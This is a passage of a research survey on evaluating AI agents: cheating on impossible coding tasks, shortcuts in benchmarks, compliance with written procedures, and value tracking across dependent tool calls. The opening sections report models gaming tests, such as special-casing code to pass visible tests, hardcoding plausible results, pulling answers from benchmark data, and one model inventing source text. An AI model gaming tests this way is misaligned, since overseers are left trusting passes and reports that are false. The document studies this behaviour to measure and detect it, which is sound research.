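In the main experiment, Ghosh collected 55 cheats and then asked each agent for a final report. All 55 reports named the special case. Sonnet and Opus, which produced 52 of the cheats, had never mentioned it without being asked. This is further evidence against innocent misreading, although a model could also work out what it had done by rereading its own code. A user who sees only the passing tests would therefore rarely learn of the shortcut, but one who asks would probably be told about it.

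Vaid found that GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when working alone under instructions that forbade special cases and offered a way to abort. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, against 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents not given that sentence also believed they were part of a team, so the sentence was not the only difference, but the 7% rate for agents working alone suggests that it accounts for most of the gap. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid's explicit ban on special cases and the option to abort may explain why it did better there than in Ghosh's experiment.

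Anthropic tests its models on its own impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, an online digest of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a shortcut rate of 37.5%, which fell to 20.0% with a prompt against shortcuts. For Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. These rates can't be ranked against the others because the problems and prompts differ, but the prompt again affected one model much more than the other.

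### Shortcuts in ordinary benchmarks

Impossible tasks detect only shortcuts aimed at passing the altered test. An agent that copied the published fix from the web would fail that test and count as honest, so researchers have to read logs to find this behaviour.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times across nine established benchmarks and used language models to search the logs from three of them for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent located the correct answer in the benchmark's own published data or in an online research paper. Other agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

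Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the flagged logs to see whether the flags were right. Reading only flagged logs can't show how many shortcuts the search missed, so the eight cases are better read as a minimum than as a rate. Flags can also be ambiguous. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which examined eight models on twenty coding tasks, flagged every model in one task for inspecting configuration files, although the task was to repair a faulty build system and required that inspection.

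How evaluators treat suspect runs can greatly change a result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no pass can be legitimate.

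The drawback of impossible tasks is that they are rare in normal use, so the cheating rate they produce can be far from the everyday frequency. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI itself counted about one seriously objectionable action by GPT-5.6 Sol per 400 of its employees' coding tasks. That count is not a cheating rate, because it also covers other misbehaviour, such as uploading sensitive data.

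*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test items that nearly duplicate the training data. Judges classified 76.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's submissions as using these shortcuts, the highest share of any model, and 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's, the lowest. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered the average by only about six percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by eight. The prompt may have had little effect because an agent can benefit from duplicated data without noticing the duplicates, whereas an agent given an impossible task has usually just seen a test fail.

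## Leaving out required steps of a written procedure

An agent that refunds a customer without checking the customer's identity may leave the database in the same state as a proper refund would, in which case only the trace of its calls shows the skipped step. Grading the trace requires rules about which calls must occur and in what order, and writing these rules by hand for a long manual is slow.

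In *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules and a logic solver checks them. *AgentLTL* generates its procedures along with its tasks, but five of MANTRA's six domains use existing documents, including a 16,644-word manual on airline cabin safety and a fan guide to playing a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The agent receives the whole document and a request that only a few passages apply to.

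### A refund as a set of rules

Suppose a shop's manual reads: "Verify the customer's identity, then issue the refund. Look up the order before any refund. Send a receipt after any refund. Close the case once the refund is made. Never give store credit instead." A customer asks for a refund and qualifies for it. MANTRA's rule types can express the manual as follows:

| Rule | Passes when |
|---|---|
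| call(issue_refund) | The agent issues the refund |
| no_call(give_credit) | The agent never gives store credit |
| after(issue_refund, look_up_order) | Every refund has an order lookup somewhere before it, or there is no refund |
| before(issue_refund, send_receipt) | Every refund has a receipt somewhere after it, or there is no refund |
| precedes(verify_identity, issue_refund) | Both calls occur, with the identity check first |
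| follows(close_case, issue_refund) | Both calls occur, with the refund first |

In the last four rules, the second tool is called the anchor. If a rule also specifies arguments, such as the order number, only a call with those arguments counts.

A valid trace is verify_identity, look_up_order, issue_refund, send_receipt, close_case. If the agent skips verify_identity but makes the other four calls, the customer still gets the refund and receipt, but the trace breaks the "precedes" rule. A run passes only if it satisfies all six rules, because an agent that does nothing satisfies three of them.

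Whether a check catches a step done too late can depend on which of two similar rules it uses. In the formulas that MANTRA gives the solver, "precedes" requires only one pair of calls in the right order. An agent that issues a refund, verifies the customer's identity and then issues a second refund satisfies this rule, even though the first refund came too early. The rule after(issue_refund, verify_identity) would catch the error because it applies to every refund.

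### How MANTRA writes and checks the rules

A program first splits the manual into passages at its headings, and a language model, GPT-5.4, links passages that refer to each other. The program then draws groups of two to four passages, favouring those it has used least. For each group, GPT-5.4 selects the relevant tools and writes four requests, along with facts such as whether an item is in stock.

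GPT-5.4 next writes the rules for each request. It separately writes a world model of the same passages, describing when an agent may call each tool and what the call changes. MANTRA translates both into logical formulas and compares them with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver looks for numbers, text and true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, or proves that none exist.

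The solver searches for a trace of at most 16 calls that obeys all the rules but uses a tool when the world model does not allow it. In an early version of one hardware-ordering task, the rules required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse picker, but in no particular order. The solver found a trace that assigned the picker first. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, then repaired the rules by adding a "precedes" rule.

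A backward search checks for rules that are too strict. For each rule, the solver looks for a trace that the world model allows and that breaks only that rule. If it finds one, the judge decides whether to keep the rule. MANTRA allows five rounds of repair, and 285 of the 703 generated tasks entered the benchmark. The conflicts that remained came mainly from ambiguous passages. Discarding them makes failures easier to interpret but also removes the parts of a manual that employees would find hardest to apply.

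If the first search finds no conflict, the solver has proved that every trace of up to 16 calls that satisfies the rules also meets the world model's conditions for the tools those rules mention. The same language model wrote both the rules and the world model, so they can agree without matching the manual. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues inspected the accepted tasks and found none in which both documents contained the same invented requirement, but they did find omissions that the solver could not detect. One task accepted only cookies for a diabetic patient, although a passage of the guide missing from the sample also lists corn, yogurt and cake. The researchers corrected that rule by hand.

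The proof is also little evidence that a required call is necessary. The world model specifies when calls are allowed, so a trace with no calls never violates it. One telecom task requires the agent to look up the customer's bills before restoring a suspended phone line, but the world model published with the task lets the agent restore the line first. The backward search would flag the lookup requirement as possibly too strict, so the requirement rests on the judgment of GPT-5.4 and the human inspectors.

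### Results by domain

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues ran six models five times on each of the 285 tasks. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, did best overall, though no model came close to full compliance. For two models with about eight billion parameters, the success rates in percent were:

| Domain | Qwen3, average run | Qwen3, all five runs | Gemma 4, average run | Gemma 4, all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
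| Cabin safety | 54.9 | 42.9 | 56.2 | 42.9 |
| Office operations | 32.8 | 14.9 | 48.5 | 38.3 |
| *Sneaky Sasquatch* | 53.5 | 23.3 | 57.7 | 48.8 |
| Airline bookings | 39.1 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 34.1 |
| Telecom | 40.0 | 29.0 | 53.5 | 38.7 |
| Retail | 28.1 | 17.5 | 28.8 | 10.5 |

Some of these domain labels may be wrong. The 42.9% for cabin safety corresponds to 27 of 63 tasks, but *MANTRA* elsewhere lists 43 cabin-safety tasks and 63 for office operations. The success rates imply the same six task counts as that list, but only telecom has the same count in both, so some domain names are probably in the wrong positions in one of the two places.

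Such a mix-up would not affect the broader finding that the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which use policies from *τ²-Bench*, were generally harder than the rest, because it would have swapped names only within each group of three.

### Missing calls and premature changes

Missing calls accounted for 76% of the 10,895 failed checks in these runs. In 58% of the failures, the agent never made a required call, and in another 18%, it never made the call that anchors an ordering rule. Forbidden calls made up 20%. Only 2% were calls made in the wrong order, partly because a missing call can't be out of order. The shares also depend on how many rules of each type the tasks contain, so they do not show which type agents are most likely to break.

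Most of the missing calls were lookups. Agents failed to fetch a retail item's details 615 times and to check the inventory 449 times. The forbidden calls included 178 purchase orders, which agents typically placed without first making the checks the manual requires. Agents also handed customers over to a human 224 times when, under the policy, they should have handled the request themselves, which looks more like giving up than haste.

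To measure haste directly, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent called a tool that changes something before any tool that only reads. The rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Airline bookings | Retail | Telecom | Cabin safety | *Sneaky Sasquatch* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 29.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
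| Gemma 4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 34.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 31.4 | 8.4 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 19.1 |

They suggest that Qwen3.6 leads in the airline and retail domains because it habitually reads before making changes. The retail figures only weakly support this. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 never made a change before reading in that domain, but they passed only 29.5% and 28.8% of runs. GPT-OSS made changes before reading most often and passed 41.8%.

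The measure is also too coarse, because a single lookup of any kind is enough to satisfy it. In one retail task, a customer asks to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups and no change, and it passed all five runs. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 looked up the order, immediately tried to change it, and failed all five. Their runs do not count as premature changes because they had looked something up first. The retail manual lists status as an attribute of an order, so the lookup had probably returned the status that should have stopped these agents. They also skipped other required lookups, but ignoring the result of the one they made was the more serious error.

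### What a missing call proves

One omission can fail several checks. A cabin-safety task about an unruly passenger has nine rules. One requires the agent to notify the pilot, and two more require it to do so before other steps, so an agent that never notifies the pilot fails three checks. An agent that replies in text without calling any tool fails seven. These text-only runs made up 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on cabin safety. The number of separate mistakes must therefore be smaller than the 10,895 failed checks.

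A check can also report a missing call when the agent did call the tool, but with the wrong arguments. Some airline rules named cities where the tool expected airport codes, and Anand, Chatzi and colleagues filtered out the failures they noticed. They attribute the difficulty of the *τ²-Bench* domains to tools with more complex arguments. If they are right, some of the calls reported as missing there were probably attempts at the right step. Anyone with the trace can check this by reading the recorded arguments.

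Sometimes an agent skips a tool call because the harness prevents it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that extracts values from the datasheets of electronic components. The harness forced each reply into a fixed format, which stopped a Qwen model from producing the token that begins a tool call. The model never opened a datasheet, but it gave correct values and invented the source text for them. It began to use the tools once Ye and Lin removed the format requirement.

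If the harness works and the trace contains no attempt at the call, the agent may have forgotten the step, judged it unnecessary or never understood the rule. MANTRA's rules do not distinguish these causes, since all three can produce the same trace. In the telecom task with the bills, for example, the customer has already said that the line is suspended. An agent that restores it without looking up the bills may have missed the rule or seen no reason to look. An agent that stops before it has gathered all the evidence can leave the same gap in the trace.

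The tester could further narrow down the cause of the omission by giving the agent only the passages behind the task, which MANTRA already records. If the agent then makes the call, it probably had trouble finding the rule in the long manual. If it still omits the call, the tester could ask it to state what the manual requires. A correct answer would make misunderstanding a less likely cause, though the question may also prompt the agent to reread the rule.

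### The same procedure, presented differently

Researchers have tried both kinds of condition on a related benchmark, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It gives agents the rules for banking, healthcare and three other services in prose, and has the same rules written as program code. Because people wrote the code, grading does not depend on how a language model interprets a manual, but people must also write code for each new service.

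The tasks vary which conditions hold, so the agent should carry out some requests and refuse others. A run passes only if the agent takes no prohibited action, the final database is correct, and every required check comes before the action that depends on it. The last condition catches agents that guess. An agent that refuses a loan without looking up the customer's credit score fails even if the refusal is correct.

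The most common error across 663 tasks was violating the required routine, which agrees with MANTRA's result. Li and colleagues also ran the tasks with only the relevant tools and rules. Every model except GPT-4o did markedly better, so some of the failures came from having to pick the relevant rules out of many. But they removed the irrelevant tools and rules together, so the results can't show which caused more trouble.

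They later expanded the benchmark to seven services and over 900 tasks and renamed it. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many strong models passed only 30% to 50% of these tasks, while reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did better.

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and tools of SOPBench but changed how the procedure was presented to the model. On 125 banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% with the original prose. It passed 86.4% when the prompt contained the same procedure rewritten as a short program, with each condition next to the tool that verifies it. It passed 92.8% when a second program tracked the agent's position in the procedure and displayed only the current part.

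Almost all the gain came from requests that the agent should refuse. Success on these rose from 68.6% to 93.0% and then to 100%, while success on permitted requests stayed between 72% and 77%. Adding the verification instructions to the original prose raised the overall score only to 76.8%, which was not statistically significant. The model could therefore carry out most of the procedures it had failed to follow, and its failures depended heavily on how the text organized the steps.

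The step-by-step display hurt weaker models. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 75.2% with the full program in the prompt to 48.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 68.8% to 54.4%. When Yu and colleagues then asked four models, including these two, to report the current step in the procedure, all four were correct every time. This suggests that the weaker models had not lost their place, although an agent may work out its position only when asked.

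GPT-4o-mini often kept checking after completing the requested action. In 19 of its 64 failed runs with the step-by-step display, the final state was correct and the agent had violated no constraint, but its calls did not match the required sequence. MANTRA would probably pass many such runs, because it allows extra lookups unless a rule forbids them.

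## Losing values between dependent calls

Many tools need a value that only another tool can supply. To send a taxi to a customer's hotel, for example, an agent must first look up the hotel's address. The taxi may go to the wrong place if the agent skips this lookup, or if it looks up the address but then passes on a different one from earlier in the conversation. In the second case, the agent has lost a value that was still in its context.

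Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates chains of dependent calls. Each task gives the agent one or more starting numbers, a list of tools (here called functions) and the name of a variable whose value it must report.

### A graph the agent cannot see

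The generator first builds a dependency graph, in which each node is a function and each arrow runs from a function to another that uses its output. The tester sets the number of required functions, the number of distractors and the depth, which is the number of arrows in the longest chain. The generator lays out one chain of that depth, adds the remaining required functions so that each supplies an input to a function already in the graph, and then adds some extra arrows at random. It never creates a cycle, so a valid order of calls always exists.

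The agent sees the functions but not the arrows between them. Each function has a random name, such as "func_yep", and a description that gives only the type and subtype of its inputs and outputs, which are also random labels. An output fits an input if both labels match. Several variables can share a type, but each has its own subtype, so the agent can work out every arrow from the descriptions. In an earlier design, an output had the same name as the input it fitted. Maekawa and colleagues found that this made the tasks too easy, so now only the starting numbers have matching names.

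Distractors come in two kinds. A connected distractor takes the output of a required function, but no required function uses what it returns. A disconnected distractor isn't linked to any required function, though it may be linked to other distractors.

All values are random three-digit numbers. A function returns its correct output only if every input is right. Otherwise it returns a random number, with no error message. The agent may call several functions at once. The run ends when the agent stops calling functions and answers, or when it has made twice the minimum number of calls.

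### Five functions and one stale value

Here is an invented task with five required functions. The starting number is 412, and the agent must report the output of func_tuq.

| Function | Takes | Correct inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| func_kel | The starting number | 412 | 538 |
| func_dor | Output of func_kel | 538 | 264 |
| func_vim | Output of func_kel | 538 | 917 |
| func_sab | Outputs of func_dor and func_vim | 264 and 917 | 385 |
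| func_tuq | Outputs of func_kel and func_sab | 538 and 385 | 620 |

The longest chain runs from func_kel through func_dor and func_sab to func_tuq, so the depth is three. An agent that reads the labels correctly can solve the task in five calls. It passes 412 to func_kel and gets 538. It passes 538 to func_dor, which returns 264, and to func_vim, which returns 917. It then passes 264 and 917 to func_sab and gets 385, and passes 538 and 385 to func_tuq and gets 620.

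Suppose the agent calls func_sab before func_vim. It has no value for the second input, so it uses 538 and receives the random number 671. It then corrects the mistake by calling func_vim and calling func_sab again with the right inputs, which returns 385. The first output, 671, is now stale, meaning that a later call has replaced it. If the agent passes 671 to func_tuq anyway, it receives another random number, such as 149, and reports that as the answer. It has made every required call, but it used the wrong value when the correct one was in its context.

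A connected distractor would give the agent another way to go wrong. Suppose func_jop takes the 385 from func_sab and returns 502. The input is valid, and nothing in the result shows that the 502 is useless. A disconnected distractor is easier to rule out because the agent has no value that fits it.

### Results for seven models from 2025

Maekawa and colleagues tested each model on graphs with 5, 10 and 20 required functions and up to 40 distractors. Success rates, in percent, and the average number of calls in failed runs were:

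| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions | Calls in failed runs, 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 |

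If every call had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5's 72.5% on five functions would imply about 28% on twenty. It scored 15.0%, so its calls became less reliable as the tasks grew, perhaps partly because one error can lead to others.

Gemini-2.5-Flash failed differently from GPT-5. Its failed runs averaged about one call at every size, and 0.0 with twenty functions and no distractors. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that it gave up when it could not find the correct path, but it made too few calls to have searched much for one. It may have given up as soon as it read the task, or the harness may have caused the problem, as Gurram found with an earlier Gemini model. These runs provide almost no information about lost values.

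Connected distractors lowered success more than disconnected ones did for most models. Maekawa and colleagues think that shared variables make it hard to tell relevant functions from irrelevant ones. An agent could avoid the problem by working backward from the target, since no required function uses a connected distractor's output. The drop in success therefore suggests that agents often work forward, calling whatever fits the values they have. In FuncBenchGen, a connected distractor always has the same input label as something on the path, so connection and resemblance can't vary separately. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical tools, varies the similarity between distractors and needed tools over five levels, which offers a way to check how much of the harm comes from resemblance alone.

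Disconnected distractors had mixed effects. GPT-5 did better with them than without any distractors, and Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the distractors made it more careful. With ten functions, GPT-5 succeeded in 28.9% of runs without distractors, compared with 38.2% across all settings. The lower figure comes from only 45 runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

GPT-5 did worse on deeper graphs. With ten required functions, it solved nearly 90% of tasks at a depth of one, where nine functions feed directly into the target, but less than 30% at depths between four and eight. Performance recovered slightly when the graph was close to a single chain, which offers fewer choices at each step. Some of the drop may come from deeper graphs also having more links to infer. At a depth of one, nine of the ten functions need only starting numbers, which the agent can match by name,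 and the generator has no room to add extra links.

The thinking budget, which controls how much a model reasons before acting, also affected performance. The main results use GPT-5's default "medium" setting. On the "minimal" setting, GPT-5 solved more than half of the five-function tasks when there were no distractors, but less than 20% when there were.

Even when GPT-5 succeeded, it made about 10% more calls than necessary, averaging 11.5 on ten-function tasks and 22.0 on twenty-function tasks. Without distractors the averages were 10.4 and 21.0, so at least half of the surplus appeared only when distractors were available. A surplus call could also be a repair rather than waste, like the second call to func_sab in the example.

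### What the four error types count

The harness labels each faulty call according to the first of four tests that the call fails. The tests check, in order, whether the function exists, whether the call has the right number of inputs, whether the agent has already obtained a value for each input, and whether those values are correct. In the example, the premature call to func_sab fails the third test because func_vim has not yet run, and the call to func_tuq with 671 fails the fourth.

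GPT-5 never failed the first two tests. Of its 6,054 faulty calls, 79.6% used a value not yet known and 20.4% used a wrong value for something already known. Across all seven models, the share that used a value not yet known was between 66.8% and 81.3%, so models of very different strength made a similar mix of errors.

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that models struggle to track which variables they have established. In most of the errors, though, the model never received the value, so it can't have lost it. It called a tool too early, skipping the call that would have returned the value. The model may have treated the skipped call as already made, which would be a failure to remember its own progress. It may have misread the labels and failed to identify the call as necessary. Or it may have recognized that a value was missing and guessed it.

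One of the GPT-5 runs that Maekawa and colleagues traced fits the second explanation best. GPT-5 never called two required functions and twice passed the target function values from irrelevant ones. An agent that had merely lost its place would probably have called the missing functions eventually. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of multi-tool benchmarks, likewise attributes many failures on such tasks to building the wrong dependency graph.

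The numbers in the trace could further distinguish these explanations. If the agent passed a number that appears nowhere earlier in the run, it made the number up. If it passed another function's output, it either misread the labels or knowingly used a substitute. With random three-digit values, an invented number would rarely match another function's output by chance. If the agent never makes the missing call later, it is less likely to have simply got the order wrong.

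The 20.4% also combines errors with different causes. In a second traced run, GPT-5 obtained the right value from one function in its fifth call, called two irrelevant functions, and then used the output of one of these instead in its ninth call, which is working-memory loss. But an agent can also use a wrong value because an earlier call was faulty. If the agent in the example had never called func_sab again, 671 would have been its only output from that function, and passing it on would have been consistent with everything the agent had seen. The harness would presumably still record a wrong value.

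Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, show how much this kind of scoring can distort results. In their chains of up to eight calls, an agent could not work out the correct values after a mistake, so comparing calls with the original solution marked all 869 later calls wrong. When they rescored the same runs by whether each call correctly continued from the value the agent actually held, accuracy after an error was only 15% lower than before it for one small model and 32% lower for another.

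The fixed order of the tests biases the shares in the opposite direction. A call with one missing value and one wrong value fails the third test and never reaches the fourth, so lost values can be counted under the more common label. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also applies its labels in a fixed order, but then traces a symptom back to its earliest cause. For example, if an agent supplied a wrong argument because it had chosen the wrong tool, the choice of tool counts as the cause. FuncBenchGen records every call and result, so testers could analyze its runs in the same way.

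GPT-5 failed 758 runs in the main experiment, with an average of about eight faulty calls per failed run. The percentages therefore give most weight to runs with many faulty calls. Counting only the first error in each run would show more directly how failures begin.

### Restating every known value

To find out whether models were losing track of values, Maekawa and colleagues changed each function to return a list of all the values the agent had obtained so far, along with the function's own output. The list includes wrong values from faulty calls. Everything in it already appears earlier in the agent's context.

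With five required functions and only connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The settings amount to 80 runs per condition, so successes rose from 50 to 65 and failures halved, which is unlikely to be chance. Most other models also improved, and the pattern was similar with ten functions. These gains are stronger evidence than the error counts because the graphs and functions stayed the same and the agent gained no new facts.

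Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 improved slightly at most or did slightly worse. Flash's result is unsurprising because it made at most one call and so had little to restate. Qwen3 made many calls, so it may have had more trouble choosing functions than keeping track of their outputs.

The result shows that presentation caused many of GPT-5's failures, but the list could help in three ways. It puts old values near the end of the context, which would help an agent that had lost them. If it gives only the latest value of each variable, it also removes stale ones like 671. And it shows which variables are still missing, which could prompt the agent to make a call it had skipped. This last effect may be important, because wrong values accounted for only about a fifth of GPT-5's errors, yet the list halved its failures. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts calls on tasks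 of all sizes and the second counts runs on small tasks, but they suggest that the list did more than restore lost values.

To tell whether an agent has lost track of its progress or lost the numbers, a tester could list only the names of the known variables. The names alone should improve the agent's performance in the first case, but in the second it would need the numbers too.

Experiments with another kind of task show that an agent can see a correct value and still fail to act on it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small Qwen models archive unlocked files while leaving locked ones alone. A background process occasionally switched a file between locked and unlocked. It reported which file had changed but not the new state, so the agent had to work out the state from the history.

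At 400 saved decision points, Mouseli and Moayedi compared what the models did when they answered directly, when they first saw an accurate table of every file's state, and when they reasoned for themselves. The share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file was:

| Model | Direct answer | Accurate table | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 16% | 4% |

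The table of states made each attempt safer, but the models also made more attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. In full runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on the files it was supposed to archive involved a file that was last stated to be "locked" and had not changed since. The model nearly always answered correctly when asked directly about such files, so it could retrieve the value but did not apply it when choosing a command.

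This may explain why GPT-5 did so poorly on FuncBenchGen with a minimal thinking budget, since the agent has to work out what each value is for as well as remember it. It also means that if restating the values doesn't help, the tester can't conclude that the agent was using them properly. The comparison is limited because Mouseli and Moayedi's models are much smaller than GPT-5 and had to deduce a changing state, whereas FuncBenchGen prints each value outright.

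Restating values is easy to add to an ordinary harness, but it repeats wrong values as well as correct ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured this risk in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, using office tasks where several steps concern the same account, ticket or other record. In 18% of the tasks that began with the right record, agents later switched to a wrong one. Forcing them to keep the first record stopped this entirely. But when Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted a wrong record at the start, the same rule raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. FuncBenchGen's list is less dangerous than this rule because the agent can ignore an entry or call the function again.

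Having a second model reread the original instruction worked better against planted errors, cutting wrong actions to 189. However, it also raised needless requests for clarification from 743 to 2,056, and the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 29.2% to 25.2%.

The agent can also store results in a program. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent calls tools from code and variables remain available from one piece of code to the next, so the agent can write a variable's name instead of copying its value. This prevents copying errors, but those may be rare. In the experiments by Noorain and colleagues, models made 389 errors when the preceding steps were correct, and all were wrong choices of tool rather than miscopied numbers. Using code would not prevent an agent from picking the wrong variable or omitting a call.

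### Silent failures and the call limit

Maekawa and colleagues have functions return random numbers because real tools sometimes accept bad inputs without reporting an error. This also helps testers, because an error message would alert the agent to its mistake and could let it find the right input by trial and error. But many real tools do report a missing or invalid input, and such a message would have shown the agent in the example at once that 538 was wrong for func_sab. The most common error in FuncBenchGen is calling a function before its inputs are known, which is probably also the error that agents could correct most easily with error messages. The success rates therefore measure how agents perform without feedback on their mistakes.

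*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of failure in retail tasks with 1,665 tools. It replaces some of the needed tools with ones that report an error, return something useless or do a slightly different job, but always leaves at least one other way to solve the task. Agents were especially vulnerable to failures without an error message. One of these silent failures gives a refund's status as "tuna", which an attentive agent can recognize as nonsense. In FuncBenchGen, any three-digit number looks as plausible as another, so agents have no such clue. Running the same FuncBenchGen graphs with error messages in place of the random numbers would show how many of the agents' failures depend on the lack of an error message.

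The call limit seems to have mattered less. In failed runs, GPT-5 averaged 7.6 calls out of a possible 10, 13.0 out of 20 and 23.7 out of 40. Most of these runs must have ended with a wrong answer rather than by reaching the call limit, particularly on the longer tasks.

The call limit is tightest on the small tasks. If the agent in the example realizes after five calls that it gave func_kel the wrong number, it has to repeat all five and has no calls left for a distractor or a second mistake. It also has few calls to spare for checking. If a function returns a new random number each time it receives wrong inputs, the agent can detect a bad call by repeating it, but repeating every call would use up the whole limit. Average scores don't show how many runs ended because the agent ran out of calls. As with the invoice task, the tester could raise the limit and see which failures disappear.

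### Dependency graphs with newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks test later models on similar tasks, though none reruns FuncBenchGen itself. The easiest tasks are those of Noorain and colleagues, in which the agent copies a number from one call to the next and chooses between tools according to whether the number is even or odd. Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open model, made no errors in 298 steps on chains of up to six calls.

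Harder graphs still cause failures. In PlanBench-XL, every task needs at least five different calls, and the agent must search for suitable tools before using them. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly when Liu and colleagues replaced none of the needed tools, and 11.36% under the most severe replacements. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's, because an agent in PlanBench-XL can also fail by searching badly for tools.

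*ArbiGraph* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating what happens to earlier answers. It links 18 mathematics problems, or 18 exercises in predicting the output of Python code, and tells the agent which problems depend on which. To receive the input for the next problem, the agent must report its answers to the problems on which that one depends. If a reported answer is wrong, the tool returns a different valid input without flagging the error, and that input leads to a different answer.

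Golikov and colleagues measured how often each model solved each problem alone, then multiplied these rates to predict its success rate on the whole graph. On chains of mathematics problems, the predicted rate for Qwen3.8-27B was 73.7%, but the model succeeded in 31.3% of runs. Averaged over three graph shapes and both kinds of problem, GPT-OSS-120B fell short of its predicted success rate by 11.0 percentage points, Qwen3.8-27B by 35.6 and Gemma-4-31B-it by 45.0.

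Lost answers caused few of these failures. In the three main graph shapes, 78% to 100% of failed runs first went wrong on a problem for which the agent had received the right input. The agents had reported the earlier answers correctly but solved the next problem incorrectly. Even the first problem in a chain, which depends on no earlier answer, became harder. Qwen3.8-27B solved such problems 98.4% of the time when they were given alone and 92.9% of the time when they began a mathematics chain. The longer prompt, or the prospect of 17 more problems, apparently made its work less accurate.

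The shape of the graph had no consistent effect, unlike in FuncBenchGen. But Gemma-4-31B-it's success rate fell by another 16.3 points when Golikov and colleagues renumbered the problems so that some came before the ones they depended on. The agent could then no longer simply work down the list, and it skipped steps more often. In mathematics, 36% of its failures began with a problem whose input it had never requested, compared with 7% under the original numbering.

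One likely reason for the difference between the two benchmarks is that ArbiGraph's prompt lists the dependencies, while FuncBenchGen leaves the agent to infer them from type labels. If so, many of the apparent lost values in FuncBenchGen come from trouble inferring the dependencies. The models and the problems also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would list the dependencies in FuncBenchGen's prompt and change nothing else. Any wrong values that remained would be better evidence of working-memory loss.

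## Losing track of a running total

An agent that has to plan its next call can fail at planning before it has a running total to track. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes that difficulty by telling the model what to do at every turn. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one or more of the words, and the model must look up their values, add them to a running total and report the new total.

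The dictionary stands in for a tool, with the word as the argument and the number as the result. The model never calls a real tool, so the experiment covers only the part of an agent's work that involves carrying a result from step to step. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any remaining errors are failures of execution, meaning failures to carry out steps that are already decided.

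Here is an invented run with one word per turn, in which the model makes a single mistake:

| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's total | Is this update correct? | Is the run still free of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, 46 | 46 | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | chair, −19 | 27 | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | bread, 84 | 111 | 101 | No | No |
| 4 | stone, −45 | 66 | 56 | Yes | No |
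| 5 | cloud, 25 | 91 | 81 | Yes | No |

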